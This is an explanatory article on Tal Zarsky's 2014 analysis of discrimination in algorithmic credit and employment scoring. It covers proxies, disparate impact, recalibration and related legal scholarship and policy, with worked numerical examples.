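# Tal Zarsky's "Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society" (2014)

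## The article, the essay it answers and its assumptions

*Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* is an article by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky about how rating people by algorithm can discriminate. The Washington Law Review published it in December 2014. It responds to *The Scored Society*, an essay by Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, law professors then at the University of Maryland, which the same journal had published that March. Citron and Pasquale answered Zarsky in a rejoinder in the same volume. Zarsky sorts the forms that discrimination by scoring can take, asks what makes each wrong, and looks for suitable remedies. He finds many ways scoring could discriminate but argues against abandoning it, since scoring done properly might even help protected groups.

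### Scoring a loan application

Scoring means using data about a person's past behavior and traits to produce a rating that predicts conduct, such as defaulting on a loan or performing poorly at work. Lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use these ratings. The best known in the United States is the FICO credit score, which runs from 300 to 850. Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised it in 1956.

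Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The lender has records of what many earlier borrowers earned, where they lived, how promptly they paid their bills and whether they repaid their loans. A statistical program finds which features were associated with default and gives each one a weight. The lender adds up the weights that apply to her, and if the total is poor, it turns her down or charges her more interest.

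Now suppose that she is Black. Race, like sex and religion, defines protected groups, which are groups that law or social norms shield from adverse treatment. The application form has no field for race, but her race can still affect the outcome. If most people in her postal district are Black, the district is a proxy for race, meaning that it correlates with membership of a protected group. A combination of factors can also be a proxy. Her occupation, the shops she uses and the length of her credit history might together predict her race quite well, even if none of them does alone.

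If a lender's formula approves 80 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants, it has a disparate impact. This means that a practice that is neutral on its face produces worse results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended them. The figures alone are not enough to determine whether the gap is wrong or unlawful.

### Citron and Pasquale's essay

Citron and Pasquale use credit scoring as their case study and argue that the scores are opaque and arbitrary and have a disparate impact on women and minorities.

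Credit scores are opaque because their formulas are trade secrets. Credit bureaus, the companies that collect records of people's debts and payments, announce only how much some broad categories count. A borrower cannot find out whether using 25 percent of her credit limit is better or worse for her score than using 15 percent. Federal law gave consumers the right to see and dispute their credit histories in 1970. Since 2003 it has also required the bureaus to disclose scores, for a fee, along with four "key factors" behind them, but not how much any factor mattered or how they turned a history into a score.

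To show that scoring is arbitrary, Citron and Pasquale cite wide differences between the scores that different bureaus give the same person, and cases in which prudent behavior seems to have lowered a score. One homeowner reportedly lost 40 points after following a website's instructions for finding out who held the mortgage. They call this case the tip of an iceberg and point to two decades of complaints. The case and the complaints show that such things happen, but not how often.

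Citron and Pasquale argue that disparate impact can start with the engineers who build a scoring system, because they choose the data and set the terms of the analysis, and their biases can enter at each step. A formula may also mark down migratory work or low-paid service jobs without anyone intending harm, and if most of those workers belong to racial minorities, minority applicants will lose out. For evidence, Citron and Pasquale turn mainly to insurance. A 2003 report to Ohio's civil rights commission concluded that insurers' use of credit scoring "very likely" had a disparate impact on poor and minority residents. The insurer Allstate paid a multimillion-dollar settlement to plaintiffs who alleged that its scoring had harmed about five million African-American and Hispanic customers, and it let the plaintiffs' experts criticize and refine its future models. A settlement is not a court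 finding, and Citron and Pasquale write that only access to the code, the programmers' notes and the algorithms would allow a proper test for bias.

Much of what they propose is therefore about access. Their model is due process, the American tradition under which the government must give people notice of a decision against them and a chance to contest it. They accept that the law does not hold private credit bureaus to this standard, and argue that its values should guide the oversight of scoring anyway. They divide scoring into four steps and attach different rights to each:

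- **Gathering data.** Once a firm holds data on more than 2,000 people, those people should be able to inspect and correct the data and learn who supplied them.
- **Calculating the score.** The method should be public by default, with a closed review where a trade secret deserves protection.
- **Passing the score on.** The person scored should receive notice. Citron and Pasquale stop short of limits on sharing, which US courts might treat as limits on speech.
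- **Using the score.** Scoring systems should need a license and undergo audits before they enter critical settings such as employment, insurance and health care. Private bodies with a federal license of their own could do the licensing, and could keep out of scores such facts as a person's presence on a data broker's list of rape victims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would do the testing. Its technologists would have access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. They would run hypothetical cases through a system and look for patterns tied to race, nationality, sexual orientation or gender. Most systems would have biannual audits, and those with a bad record would have more frequent ones. Citron and Pasquale think the agency's existing power over unfair trade practices would cover part of this program. In 2008 the FTC used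 that power against CompuCredit, a credit card company that reduced customers' credit under an undisclosed model. The model penalized customers for charging things like personal counseling to their cards.

Citron and Pasquale propose two further remedies for individuals. An audit trail would permanently record the correlations and inferences that led to a score, so that the person scored, or a neutral expert sworn to confidentiality, could find mistakes. Interactive modeling would let people see how a change in their behavior would change their score. Citron and Pasquale imagine a consumer with a bill 30 days overdue, who can take out a payday loan at a very high interest rate and pay now, or work overtime and pay in 40 days. The loan may be worth it if letting the bill reach 60 days would lower her score by 100 points, but she should probably wait if the drop would be only five. Bureaus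 may be unable to predict how a future version of the formula would score her choices, but they could run them through old versions.

Scorers will object that people who know the formula will game it. Citron and Pasquale concede that if everyone learned that four credit accounts was ideal, the people most desperate for a loan would be the most likely to open or close accounts until they had four. But they reply that most signals of good credit are hard to fake, and that fear of gaming is no reason to withhold a formula from a regulator bound to secrecy.

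### What Zarsky adds

Suppose the FTC gets its access and finds that a lender's formula marks people down for living in certain districts where most residents are Black. Every entry in the applicant's file is correct, the lender has told her exactly how the formula works, and the districts it marks down do have higher default rates. Testing can reveal the pattern, but not whether the lender is doing anything wrong.

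In Zarsky's view, data protection principles, such as the right to see one's data and have errors corrected, already offer a way to deal with inaccuracy and secrecy. He argues that discrimination needs its own theory because it can survive in a system that is both accurate and open. He had come close to this point a year earlier in *Transparent Predictions* (2013), where he studied the government's use of predictive models in tax collection and law enforcement and asked why the public should be able to see how they work. His reasons included efficiency, privacy and autonomy, but he also found that disclosure can undermine a policy and spread stereotypes. The 2013 article ends with the risks of prediction that transparency cannot reduce and that call for other kinds of regulation.

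Zarsky holds that a score can raise a problem of discrimination even if it separates people who differ in their likelihood of default. On a common understanding, to discriminate is to treat like people unlike, and a lender who follows such a score only treats different people differently. But someone still has to decide which differences may count. Nearly any two applicants differ in hundreds of ways, and law and social norms put some of those differences off limits even when they predict default. Zarsky's *Mine Your Own Business!* (2003) had already described public policy as regarding race, gender and nationality as irrelevant or unsuitable grounds for telling individuals apart. Calling a trait unsuitable allows that it might predict conduct and still be a bad basis for a decision.

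In 2003, however, Zarsky was far less worried. He imagined a shopper, Ms. Red, who belonged to a minority group that an online store charged higher prices. He thought such cases should play little part in the debate over data mining, the automated search for unknown patterns in large databases, because specific rules could deal with them. Automation might even reduce bias, because a human analyst who starts with a prejudiced hunch will test it, perhaps find some statistical support, and never test the alternatives. A program can group customers without a starting hypothesis. He conceded in a footnote that discrimination could hide behind a façade of scientific evidence, and suggested barring the problematic variables from the analysis. In the 2014 article he examines that worry in full, but still hopes that machines may do better than people.

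Zarsky's 2014 article is theoretical and leaves legal doctrine to later work, so when he calls a practice wrong he is making a moral claim, and a court might disagree. He divides the practices that harm protected groups into explicit discrimination, implicit discrimination and disparate impact, then turns more briefly to unfairness unrelated to protected groups. He considers several justifications for calling practices wrong, rather than deriving every wrong from one principle, and asks which of them applies to which practice. A reader who rejects one justification can therefore keep the rest of the analysis. However, the method offers no way to rank two justifications when they conflict.

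He also presumes that private firms may act on their preferences. A lender may choose its customers for good or foolish reasons, and anyone who wants to restrict that choice must justify the restriction. He differs most here from Citron and Pasquale, who describe algorithmic decision-makers as "sovereign over important aspects of individual lives". They would hold scorers to a higher standard than the average firm and require them to justify themselves from the outset. The right starting point probably depends on how easily the applicant can go elsewhere. One eccentric lender among fifty does little harm, but if all fifty buy the same score, an applicant rejected by one is likely to be rejected by nearly all of them.

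### The two assumptions, and the rejoinder's attack

For his analysis, Zarsky assumes that scores reflect real correlations, with an acceptable level of error, and that the people who use them apply them as designed. This excludes cases where the problem is easy to identify, such as a score that is wrong or a loan officer who ignores the score to turn away applicants he dislikes. Zarsky can then focus on the harder case of scores that work as intended.

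In their rejoinder, Citron and Pasquale dispute both that scores are accurate and that firms use them as designed. On accuracy, they point to errors in credit reports, which carry over into the scores that bureaus calculate from those reports. They add that scores for talent may penalize victims of online harassment. Some of these scores depend on how other people rate a candidate's contributions online, so a campaign of hostile ratings could look like evidence of poor work. A victim who stops posting to escape the abuse would also have little left to be rated on. On how firms use scores, they cite the abuses of subprime lending, the business of making more expensive loans to people with weak credit. Their original essay had described how credit scores made that market seem precise while middlemen collected enormous fees and millions of homebuyers faced ruin.

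These are serious objections to scoring as it was in 2014, but they do not refute Zarsky. He argues that some uses of scores are wrong even if the scores are accurate and staff apply them faithfully. Evidence that scores are often inaccurate or misapplied does not undermine that claim. If it is wrong to use postal districts as a stand-in for race when the score is accurate, it is still wrong when the score has errors.

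The conclusions that favor scoring are more vulnerable to the rejoinder. A lender who defends a disparity by saying that the score predicts default loses that defense if the score predicts badly, and Zarsky's case for keeping scoring likewise depends on scores that work as their makers promise. The rejoinder limits his case to systems that someone has checked, which is a reason to want the audits that Citron and Pasquale propose. Much also depends on what "acceptable" error means. A lender can tolerate many mistaken refusals if its loans make money overall, while each person it wrongly refuses bears the full consequences of the mistake.

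The harassment example also makes it harder to separate inaccuracy from discrimination. If harassers single out women or minorities, the errors in a talent score will fall mostly on those groups, and the same defect will concern both data protection and discrimination theory. A right to correct one's data would not help much, because the hostile ratings were posted, so the record of them is accurate.

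## Discrimination that can be traced to the scorer's choices

Zarsky starts with five types of harm that someone on the scorer's side wanted, allowed or could have prevented. In explicit discrimination, the score uses membership of a protected group as a factor. Masking, the subconscious bias of analysts, tainted datasets and blatant proxies work without such a factor, and he groups them as implicit discrimination. He draws on four ideas to explain what is wrong with them. A score may treat people unequally when they should count as alike. It may express a belief that some people are worth less than others, or insult them whatever anyone believes. Or the outcome may be the problem, for instance if a group that already has little access to credit gets even less.

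### Explicit use of race

Suppose the lender adds a field for race to its car loan form, and its program gives "Black" a negative weight. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment record now get different scores because of their race. This is plainly unequal treatment, and a Black applicant has good reason to feel insulted. It is harder to establish that the lender believes Black people have lesser worth. A lender who despises Black customers does believe this, but a lender whose program found a correlation between race and default may not, so the wrong cannot depend entirely on contempt.

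A lender's program might choose thirty factors from hundreds of candidates and include race, even though the lender never looked for it. Zarsky still calls the discrimination intentional, because people decided to let the program consider race and to use the resulting formula. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz come close to this view in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020). They assume that software cannot have intentions, but they count its discrimination as intentional if a person builds in a discriminatory aim or method, or knows that the program is discriminating and keeps using it.

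The remedy is to keep race out of the data. This ends explicit discrimination by definition, but the data still includes the factors that correlate with race.

### Masking and subconscious bias

A lender that wants to turn away Black customers can do so without including race in the score, by choosing neutral-looking factors that it knows will lower their scores. Zarsky takes this idea, called masking, from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, but the practice is older than scoring software. In the mid-twentieth century, state and federal laws banned banks and insurers from discriminating by race. Prince and Schwarcz recount that many of these firms then refused to serve districts where most residents were Black, and gave other reasons in public. Studies of this practice, known as redlining, found that it did not accurately reflect the risk in those districts.

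Masking is wrong for the same reasons as explicit discrimination, and US law treats it as disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait. But masking is hard to prove. A postal district may predict default quite well, so a lender who chose it out of prejudice can give the same explanation as one who did not, and testing the score's accuracy will not distinguish them. An investigator would need internal emails, or the programmers' notes that Citron and Pasquale want regulators to see. Banning a factor altogether may be easier than banning its use for a bad reason.

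Citron and Pasquale warned that analysts can bring biases to a score, and analysts may also be unaware of those biases. An analyst who vaguely associates Black neighborhoods with risk may test postal districts early and stop looking for other predictors once the districts show some predictive power, even though length of employment would have predicted risk just as well. An applicant from one of those neighborhoods then suffers unequal treatment, although nobody meant to harm her.

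Whether this is discrimination depends on what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. The legal philosopher Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, imagines a manager, Jack, who sincerely rejects race as a ground for hiring but unconsciously sees a Black candidate, Jamal, as less qualified and hires a white candidate instead. In terms Hellman takes from the philosopher Lily Hu, Jack has not discriminated by race on the reasons view, where only what he took as a reason counts, but he has on the causes view, where what produced his decision counts.

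Hellman favors the causes view, and Zarsky needs something like it to keep subconscious bias on his list. But the view is hard to limit. Race can also affect a person's income, through discrimination at work or poor schooling, and income affects credit scores. If any causal path from race to the score were enough, a lender that used income would be in much the same position as Jack. Hellman avoids this result by treating the causal link as necessary but not sufficient. Zarsky avoids it by looking for a fault in the scorer. Jack's bias is such a fault, but the lender did not cause the applicant's low income.

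A rule against bad motives cannot address a bias that analysts do not know they have. The remedy has to change how they work, perhaps by requiring them to record a reason for each choice or by leaving more choices to software, which Zarsky hopes will be less prone to prejudice.

### Tainted datasets

Even a fair-minded analyst may reproduce prejudice from old records. If an employer trains a program on its managers' past ratings of staff, and the managers marked women down, the program will learn to give low scores to applicants who resemble those women. It may predict the ratings very accurately, since that is what the employer trained it to do. The prejudice of a few managers then affects everyone who applies.

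Zarsky finds intent here too, in a broad sense. The employer is reckless if it uses ratings it knows may be prejudiced, and negligent if it misses a risk that a careful employer would have noticed. Zarsky concedes that this stretches the meaning of intent and that US doctrine is narrower.

*Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 Supreme Court case that Hellman discusses, shows how large the gap is. Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs at a time when 97.7 percent of veterans were men. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of women only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on them, not merely "in spite of" it. A reckless employer acts in spite of a risk, and a negligent one has not noticed it, so neither would meet that test. *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a state, and private employers are governed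 by statutes, but disparate treatment under those statutes also requires intent.

The wider notion causes difficulties within Zarsky's scheme. Two employers might buy the same tainted score. One examines it with all reasonable care and finds nothing, while the other never looks. Under the wider notion, only the second has discriminated implicitly, and the first employer's case becomes one of disparate impact, although both turn away the same women. Negligence is also an odd basis for a charge of discrimination, because it faults the employer for carelessness rather than for its view of women. In its favor, the standard can rise over time, because employers will find it harder to plead ignorance as knowledge of tainted data spreads.

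The remedy is to clean the data or stop using them. The employer could discard the ratings of managers with a record of bias, or train the program to predict sales instead. But sales figures may also reflect prejudice if managers gave women the worst territories.

### Blatant proxies

Zarsky's examples of blatant proxies include buying halal meat and never shopping on Jewish holidays. Each is a single factor so closely tied to a protected group that using it amounts to singling out the group. In his view, using such a factor is objectionable whatever the motive or effect, mainly because it insults the group. A lender who marks people down for buying halal meat therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that the program found the factor on its own, or that Muslims still get as many loans as before.

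Zarsky says that blatant proxies don't fit neatly into either of his classes, explicit and implicit discrimination. The discrimination is not explicit, because religion is not a factor in the score. Implicit discrimination is supposed to come from the scorer's intent, bias or carelessness, and using a blatant proxy is wrong even without any of these. The table in his article nevertheless lists blatant proxies as implicit. A reader who relied on the table might think that a careful and well-meaning lender has a defense, but Zarsky's argument rules that out.

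The proposed remedy is to remove such factors from the analysis, as with race itself, which requires a way to recognize them. Suppose a lender has 10,000 customers, 500 of whom belong to a religious minority. Its program considers a purchase pattern, such as a break in shopping on the minority's holy days, and whether the customer lives in a certain postcode.

| | Purchase pattern | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
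| Customers flagged | 480 | 2,000 |
| Members of the minority among them | 456 | 300 |
| Members as a share of those flagged | 95% | 15% |
| Share of all members flagged | 91% | 60% |
| Share of all non-members flagged | 0.3% | 18% |

The purchase pattern looks like a blatant proxy and the postcode probably does not, but Zarsky's article sets no threshold between 15 and 95 percent. It also does not specify which percentage to use. The postcode seems fairly harmless if the measure is the share of flagged people who are minority members, but much less so if it is the share of minority members who are flagged. Zarsky's claim that effect does not matter suggests the first measure. By that measure, a shop with 19 minority members among its 20 customers would be as blatant a proxy as the purchase pattern, although lowering its customers' scores would affect less than 4 percent of the minority.

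### Whether removing a proxy works

Deleting the purchase pattern may not help members of the minority get loans. Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a program can't use a predictive trait or its obvious proxies, it will find less obvious ones.

Suppose that members default 4 percentage points more often than other customers, for reasons that nothing else in the lender's data captures, and that the purchase pattern and the postcode are related to default only through membership. The people a factor flags then default more often than everyone else by 4 points times the difference between the two groups' shares of members. For the purchase pattern, this is 4 × (95% − 0.5%), or about 3.8 points. If the lender deletes the pattern, the program can still improve its predictions by using the postcode, for which the difference is 4 × (15% − 2.5%), or 0.5 points. One postcode recovers little of the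 lost information, but a program can recover more by combining hundreds of weak proxies. The penalty also falls on more non-members, since the postcode flags 1,700 of them and the pattern flagged only 24.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, a 2008 US law, already bars employers and health insurers from using genetic test results and obvious proxies for them, such as family medical history and visits to genetic counselors. Prince and Schwarcz expect that a program without these data could instead use membership in a genetics group on social media, or a combination of location, web browsing and shopping that no inspector would recognize as a proxy. They accept that such bans can still stop people who discriminate on purpose.

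Prince and Schwarcz's argument applies only to traits that are "directly predictive", meaning that they carry information about the outcome that the other available data do not capture more directly. If members of the minority defaulted more often only because they had shorter credit histories, adding the length of each history to the data would reduce the problem, because religion and its proxies would no longer improve the program's predictions. Prince and Schwarcz reason from how these programs work and from hypothetical cases, so they do not establish how often lenders' models behave this way.

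Whether removing a factor from a score has failed also depends on why it was removed. In Prince and Schwarcz's view, laws against using directly predictive traits aim mainly at outcomes. A woman with a genetic risk of cancer is no better off if an insurer detects it through her shopping rather than a genetic test. But if the objection to a blatant proxy is that it insults people, removing it works even when the program finds an obscure substitute. The unequal outcome then remains as a separate problem.

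Prince and Schwarcz suggest, among other remedies, models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted factors. In the example, a program given data on religion while setting its weights would give the postcode no weight, and the lender could then score everyone without counting religion. This requires data on customers' religion. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, raises a deeper objection in the case of race, which is that the method assumes race is separable from its proxies, but officials have long used such proxies to decide who belongs to which race. When Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, sought US citizenship in the 1920s, the Supreme Court was asked whether he was white in a question that listed his caste, ancestry and birthplace.

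### Attempts to define a proxy

Since Zarsky wrote, several scholars have tried to define when a factor counts as a proxy. Under Prince and Schwarcz's statistical test, a neutral factor that harms a protected group is a proxy if its usefulness comes at least partly from its connection with the group. They imagine a life insurer whose pricing model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Membership is a proxy for genetic information because it would probably stop predicting claims once the model accounted for genetic risk. It is not a proxy for race, even if Black customers pay more, because it would probably still predict claims if the model accounted for race.

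Hellman objects that this test misses a lender whose program uses postcodes without knowing anyone's race. Postcodes would still predict repayment with race held constant, because they also reflect wealth and income. She reads Prince and Schwarcz as requiring all of a factor's predictive power to come from race, and her objection works against that test, but their definition requires only some of it to. For Zarsky's purposes, the problem is instead that the test does not separate blatant proxies from others. In the example above, the purchase pattern and the postcode both predict default only through religion, so both are proxies, though only one is blatant.

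Other accounts define proxies differently. Hellman once proposed, and later criticized, a historical account on which a factor is a proxy if past discrimination explains its correlation with the group. This includes postcodes in segregated cities, but probably not purchases of halal meat, which Muslims buy for religious reasons. On the intentional account in *Feeney*, a factor is a proxy only if someone chose it because of the correlation. This includes masking, but almost no factors that a program finds for itself. It may also include factors chosen to help a group. Hellman quotes a Justice Department memorandum of July 2025 that warns recipients of federal money that neutral criteria can be unlawful proxies if they are intended to advantage people by race or another protected trait.

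Hellman thinks all three accounts describe real uses of the word "proxy", and that the useful question is when the law or morality should treat a factor as the protected trait. Her answer depends on what using the factor expresses. If a hiring program marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, it demeans women in much the same way as marking them down for their sex. She finds postcodes a closer case, because the well-known history of redlining gives them some of the same meaning. In her view, a university that favors applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a proxy for race, even if it hopes to admit more Black students. Her account is close to Zarsky's idea of insult and explains his halal example well. But it provides no numerical threshold either, and people may disagree about what a factor expresses. An obscure combination of phone model and shopping hours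 could also identify a minority with 95 percent accuracy without expressing anything to anyone.

Courts have not defined "proxy" consistently. In a case about elections in Hawaii, the Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race, although the rule would have let a white resident vote if one sixty-fourth of his ancestry came from people living in the islands in 1778. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that "freedmen", meaning people freed from slavery, was not a good proxy for race, because not all Black Americans had been slaves. Gamal takes Thomas's reasoning to imply that a proxy must match the group perfectly. By that standard, the purchase pattern would not qualify, because it flags 24 non-members.

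Nearly every input correlates with race to some degree, so removing every proxy is not feasible. Gamal argues in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* that developers decide which proxies to remove, often by intuition. They may delete postcodes and keep other factors that correlate with race just as strongly, without having to defend the choice. Gamal regards this as a moral and political decision that developers cannot settle with any statistical technique.

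Some scholars still hope to give courts a workable test. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate tests for European Union law of "proxy capacity", a factor's ability to stand in for a protected trait, and "proxy use", an algorithm's reliance on it. Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, would compare algorithms by their total "proxy power". He imagines a bank that predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both factors lose all their predictive power once the model includes marital status, so they are proxies for divorce. In his view, the bank should switch to military service, which in his example has no connection with marital status, if it predicts default equally well.

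Fagan also suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on proxy power as they learn more, which would provide the kind of threshold that Zarsky's article lacks. Without a cap, Fagan's comparison would let a lender keep the halal factor if every alternative predicted default less well, but Zarsky would remove the factor even then.

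## Unequal results without intent

Zarsky next imagines that an audit finds members of a minority get worse scores than other people, but an inquiry finds no masking, biased analysts or tainted data. In the car lender's case, the minority might have lower incomes and shorter credit histories, and the formula might correctly reflect the resulting risk. Anyone who still wants to forbid the result needs a reason that does not depend on proving the lender was at fault. Zarsky considers four: the result may signal intent that the inquiry missed, segregate the minority, stigmatize it, or compound past wrongs.

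### Four reasons to forbid the result

An inquiry can miss hidden intent because masking is hard to prove, so a regulator might treat the disparity itself as a warning. The warning is less reliable the more often honest lenders produce the same pattern. Suppose that 5 of every 100 lenders are masking and all 5 produce a disparity, but 60 of the 95 honest lenders also produce one because incomes differ between the groups. Then only 5 of the 65 lenders with a disparity, or about 8 percent, are masking, and an inquiry that finds no intent lowers the figure further. A disparity is therefore a good reason to investigate and make the lender explain it, but a weak reason to ban it outright.

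Segregation is harmful whether those who cause it are hostile, careless or blameless. If one formula denies members of a minority mortgages and another keeps them out of jobs, they may end up living and working apart from everyone else. But this argument applies only to scores that control access to something important. If a shop sends members of a minority fewer discount coupons, for example, that hardly changes where they live or work.

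A pattern of low scores can also stigmatize a group by leading people to believe that its members are bad risks. Landlords and employers who believe this may act on it in dealings unrelated to the score, and against members whose own scores are good. Even accurate scores can have this effect, because a true average still misdescribes many individuals. But people can stigmatize the group this way only if they know about the pattern.

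The argument from past wrongs is easiest to see with redlining, which kept many Black families from buying homes. Their grandchildren inherited less and have smaller savings, so a lender that counts savings adds to the harm other banks did. The argument covers only groups with such a history, and only the part of a disparity that comes from it. It also leaves open why this lender should bear the cost. Zarsky presumes that private firms may choose their customers, and a lender founded last year took no part in redlining. The government could instead spread the cost among taxpayers through grants or public loans.

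### Credit and jobs, marketing and insurance

Zarsky's case for banning disparate impact without intent depends largely on what the score is used for. In credit and employment, the danger of segregation supports a ban. In marketing and insurance, that danger is weaker, and the case for a ban rests on stigma. Citron and Pasquale agree in their rejoinder that protection should vary with the harm a score can do.

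These sectors overlap. US mortgage lenders require borrowers to insure their homes, so an insurer that prices a minority out of home insurance also keeps its members from buying homes with a mortgage. Marketing software can determine who sees an ad for a job or an apartment. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a Justice Department lawsuit alleging that its system for delivering housing ads discriminated by race and other traits. Sorting scores by what people stand to lose would fit Zarsky's reasoning better than sorting them by industry.

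Secrecy weakens the stigma argument in ordinary marketing. If nobody outside a store knows that its formula offers members of a religious minority fewer discounts, no outsider can think less of them because of it. Suspicion that the store is masking intentional discrimination is a reason to disclose the pattern, but disclosure could create stigma. If an auditor published the pattern to find out whether the store was masking, news reports could say that a computer rated the minority as poor customers, and many more people would learn of it. Zarsky had warned in 2013 that disclosure can spread stereotypes, which is a reason to keep a score secret.

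A confidential audit, like the closed reviews that Citron and Pasquale propose for trade secrets, would ease this conflict. A regulator could find the pattern and make the store change it without announcing it. But if the pattern can stay secret, preventing stigma is a weak reason to demand the change. The stigma argument is stronger against patterns that are likely to leak or that customers can work out by comparing offers. The wording of a finding also matters, because a report that a store overcharged a minority blames the store.

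### Removing factors and recalibrating

Suppose that 1,000 majority and 500 minority applicants seek loans. The lender approves 600 of the majority applicants (60 percent) and 210 of the minority applicants (42 percent), so the minority approval rate is 0.70 times the majority rate. In employment, federal agencies have followed a four-fifths guideline since 1978, under which they generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact. The guideline does not bind lenders, but this example uses 0.80 as a target.

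The lender can correct the result by removing a factor that contributes to the gap, such as postal district, and scoring everyone again. It can also recalibrate, keeping the formula but adjusting the scores or cut-offs by group until the results reach the target. The table assumes the lender has money for only 810 loans.

| | Majority approved, of 1,000 | Minority approved, of 500 | Ratio of approval rates |
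|---|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 600 | 210 | 0.70 |
| Postal district removed | 585 | 225 | 0.77 |
| Original formula, recalibrated | 578 | 232 | 0.80 |

The figures for removal are invented, and a real lender could not know its own until it tried. The figures for recalibration follow from the target. Moving 21 loans from majority to minority applicants gives a ratio of 0.798, and moving 22 gives 0.803.

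To move the 22 loans, the lender might replace the single cut-off of 650 points with 640 for minority applicants and 655 for majority applicants. A minority applicant with 645 points would then get a loan, while a majority applicant with 652 would not. This is explicit discrimination in Zarsky's sense because the lender takes group membership into account. The 22 people who lose their loans could complain of unequal treatment, as a Black applicant could if the lender gave race a negative weight.

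Defenders of recalibration can reply that the other wrongs Zarsky finds in explicit discrimination are absent here. The lender does not think less of majority applicants, and it narrows a gap in access to credit. The financial cost may also be small. If 9 percent of applicants just above the old cut-off would default and 11 percent of those just below it, replacing 22 of the first group with 22 of the second adds less than half a default on average. With more money to lend, the lender could approve 30 more minority applicants and reach exactly 0.80 without taking a loan away from anyone. But if the money is limited, none of this helps the applicant with 652 points.

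Removing a factor is easier to defend, because one formula still applies to everyone. But the lender removed postal district because of its effect on a protected group, and some majority applicants lost loans as a result. The Supreme Court considered a similar decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), after the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done much better. The Court held that discarding the results was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court left employers more freedom to consider a test's effects on racial groups while designing it.

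Congress has been stricter about recalibration in employment. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, religion or sex. Employers have also lost some protection for other measures that favor a group. In June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

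The target is crude. If a lender approves 6 of 10 majority applicants and 2 of 5 minority applicants, the ratio of their approval rates is 0.67, but one more minority approval would make the rates equal. A lender that approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of the other easily meets the target, although it refuses applicants from the second group five times as often.

### Data on race and religion

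Nobody can calculate these ratios without knowing who belongs to which group. Keeping race out of a lender's records prevents the lender from using it as a factor, but also prevents an auditor from checking whether outcomes differ by race. US rules require mortgage lenders to collect data on race and generally forbid other lenders to ask. Auditors of car loans therefore often estimate borrowers' race from surnames and addresses.

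Such estimates can hide part of a disparity. Suppose that an auditor of the 1,500 applications misclassifies 100 majority applicants as minority and 100 minority applicants as majority, and that these applicants were approved at the same rates as their true groups. The auditor will calculate approval rates of 58.2 and 45.6 percent, a ratio of 0.78 instead of the true 0.70.

There is therefore a strong case for collecting the data if anyone is to look for disparate impact. But a lender could use the same data to discriminate, or someone could steal it. One safeguard is to give the data to an auditor and withhold it from the staff who build or apply the score.

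The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a narrow exception of this kind. Article 10(5) allows providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and hiring software, to process sensitive data such as race and religion where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

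US policy on employment data has moved the other way. A requirement about 60 years old has made tens of thousands of private employers report the makeup of their workforces each year. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending it, as ABC News reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The EEOC (2026) took comments on the proposal until August 24. Because the reports count employees and not rejected applicants, they could not show how a hiring score affected who was hired, but they could help an investigator decide where to look.

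### Whether accuracy is a defense

US employment law has a procedure for cases like Zarsky's hypothetical. The worker first shows that a particular practice has a disparate impact. The employer can then argue business necessity, meaning that the needs of the job or business justify the practice. The worker can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

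Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, argue that data mining makes the employer's defense too easy. Under the case law and the EEOC's guidelines, an employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts performance at work, and data mining is designed to find predictive correlations. A worker who cannot show that the correlations are spurious may lose, even if the correlations reflect old prejudice or other people's discrimination. Zarsky assumes in his hypothetical that the score is accurate, so the defense would probably succeed. Barocas and Selbst also warn that changing the results afterward, as in recalibration, is legally and politically contested.

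Selmi, in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021), is more confident in the existing law. He argues that disparate impact doctrine lets courts review algorithms adequately, including opaque ones, and that many algorithms are not opaque. He also thinks critics overrate the human judgment they compare algorithms with. Research has found that unstructured job interviews have no predictive value and can make assessments worse, and that interviewers tend to choose people like themselves. Selmi cites a study in which online mortgage lenders discriminated less than traditional ones.

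The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A court might review a hiring score competently, find that it predicts performance well and uphold it. The doctrine would then have worked in Selmi's sense, but the disadvantage that worries Barocas and Selbst would remain. Selmi's comparison of scores with human decisions gives a good reason to prefer a score to an interview, but it does not help in choosing between two scores.

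The search for an alternative matters more here. Suppose an employer's formula would predict performance just as well without postal district and would reject fewer minority applicants. A worker who finds this alternative can still challenge the original formula, even though it is accurate. Programs can often produce several formulas that are nearly equal in accuracy but affect a minority differently. A worker would usually need the employer's data to find them, so Selmi's confidence is most justified where courts grant access to that data.

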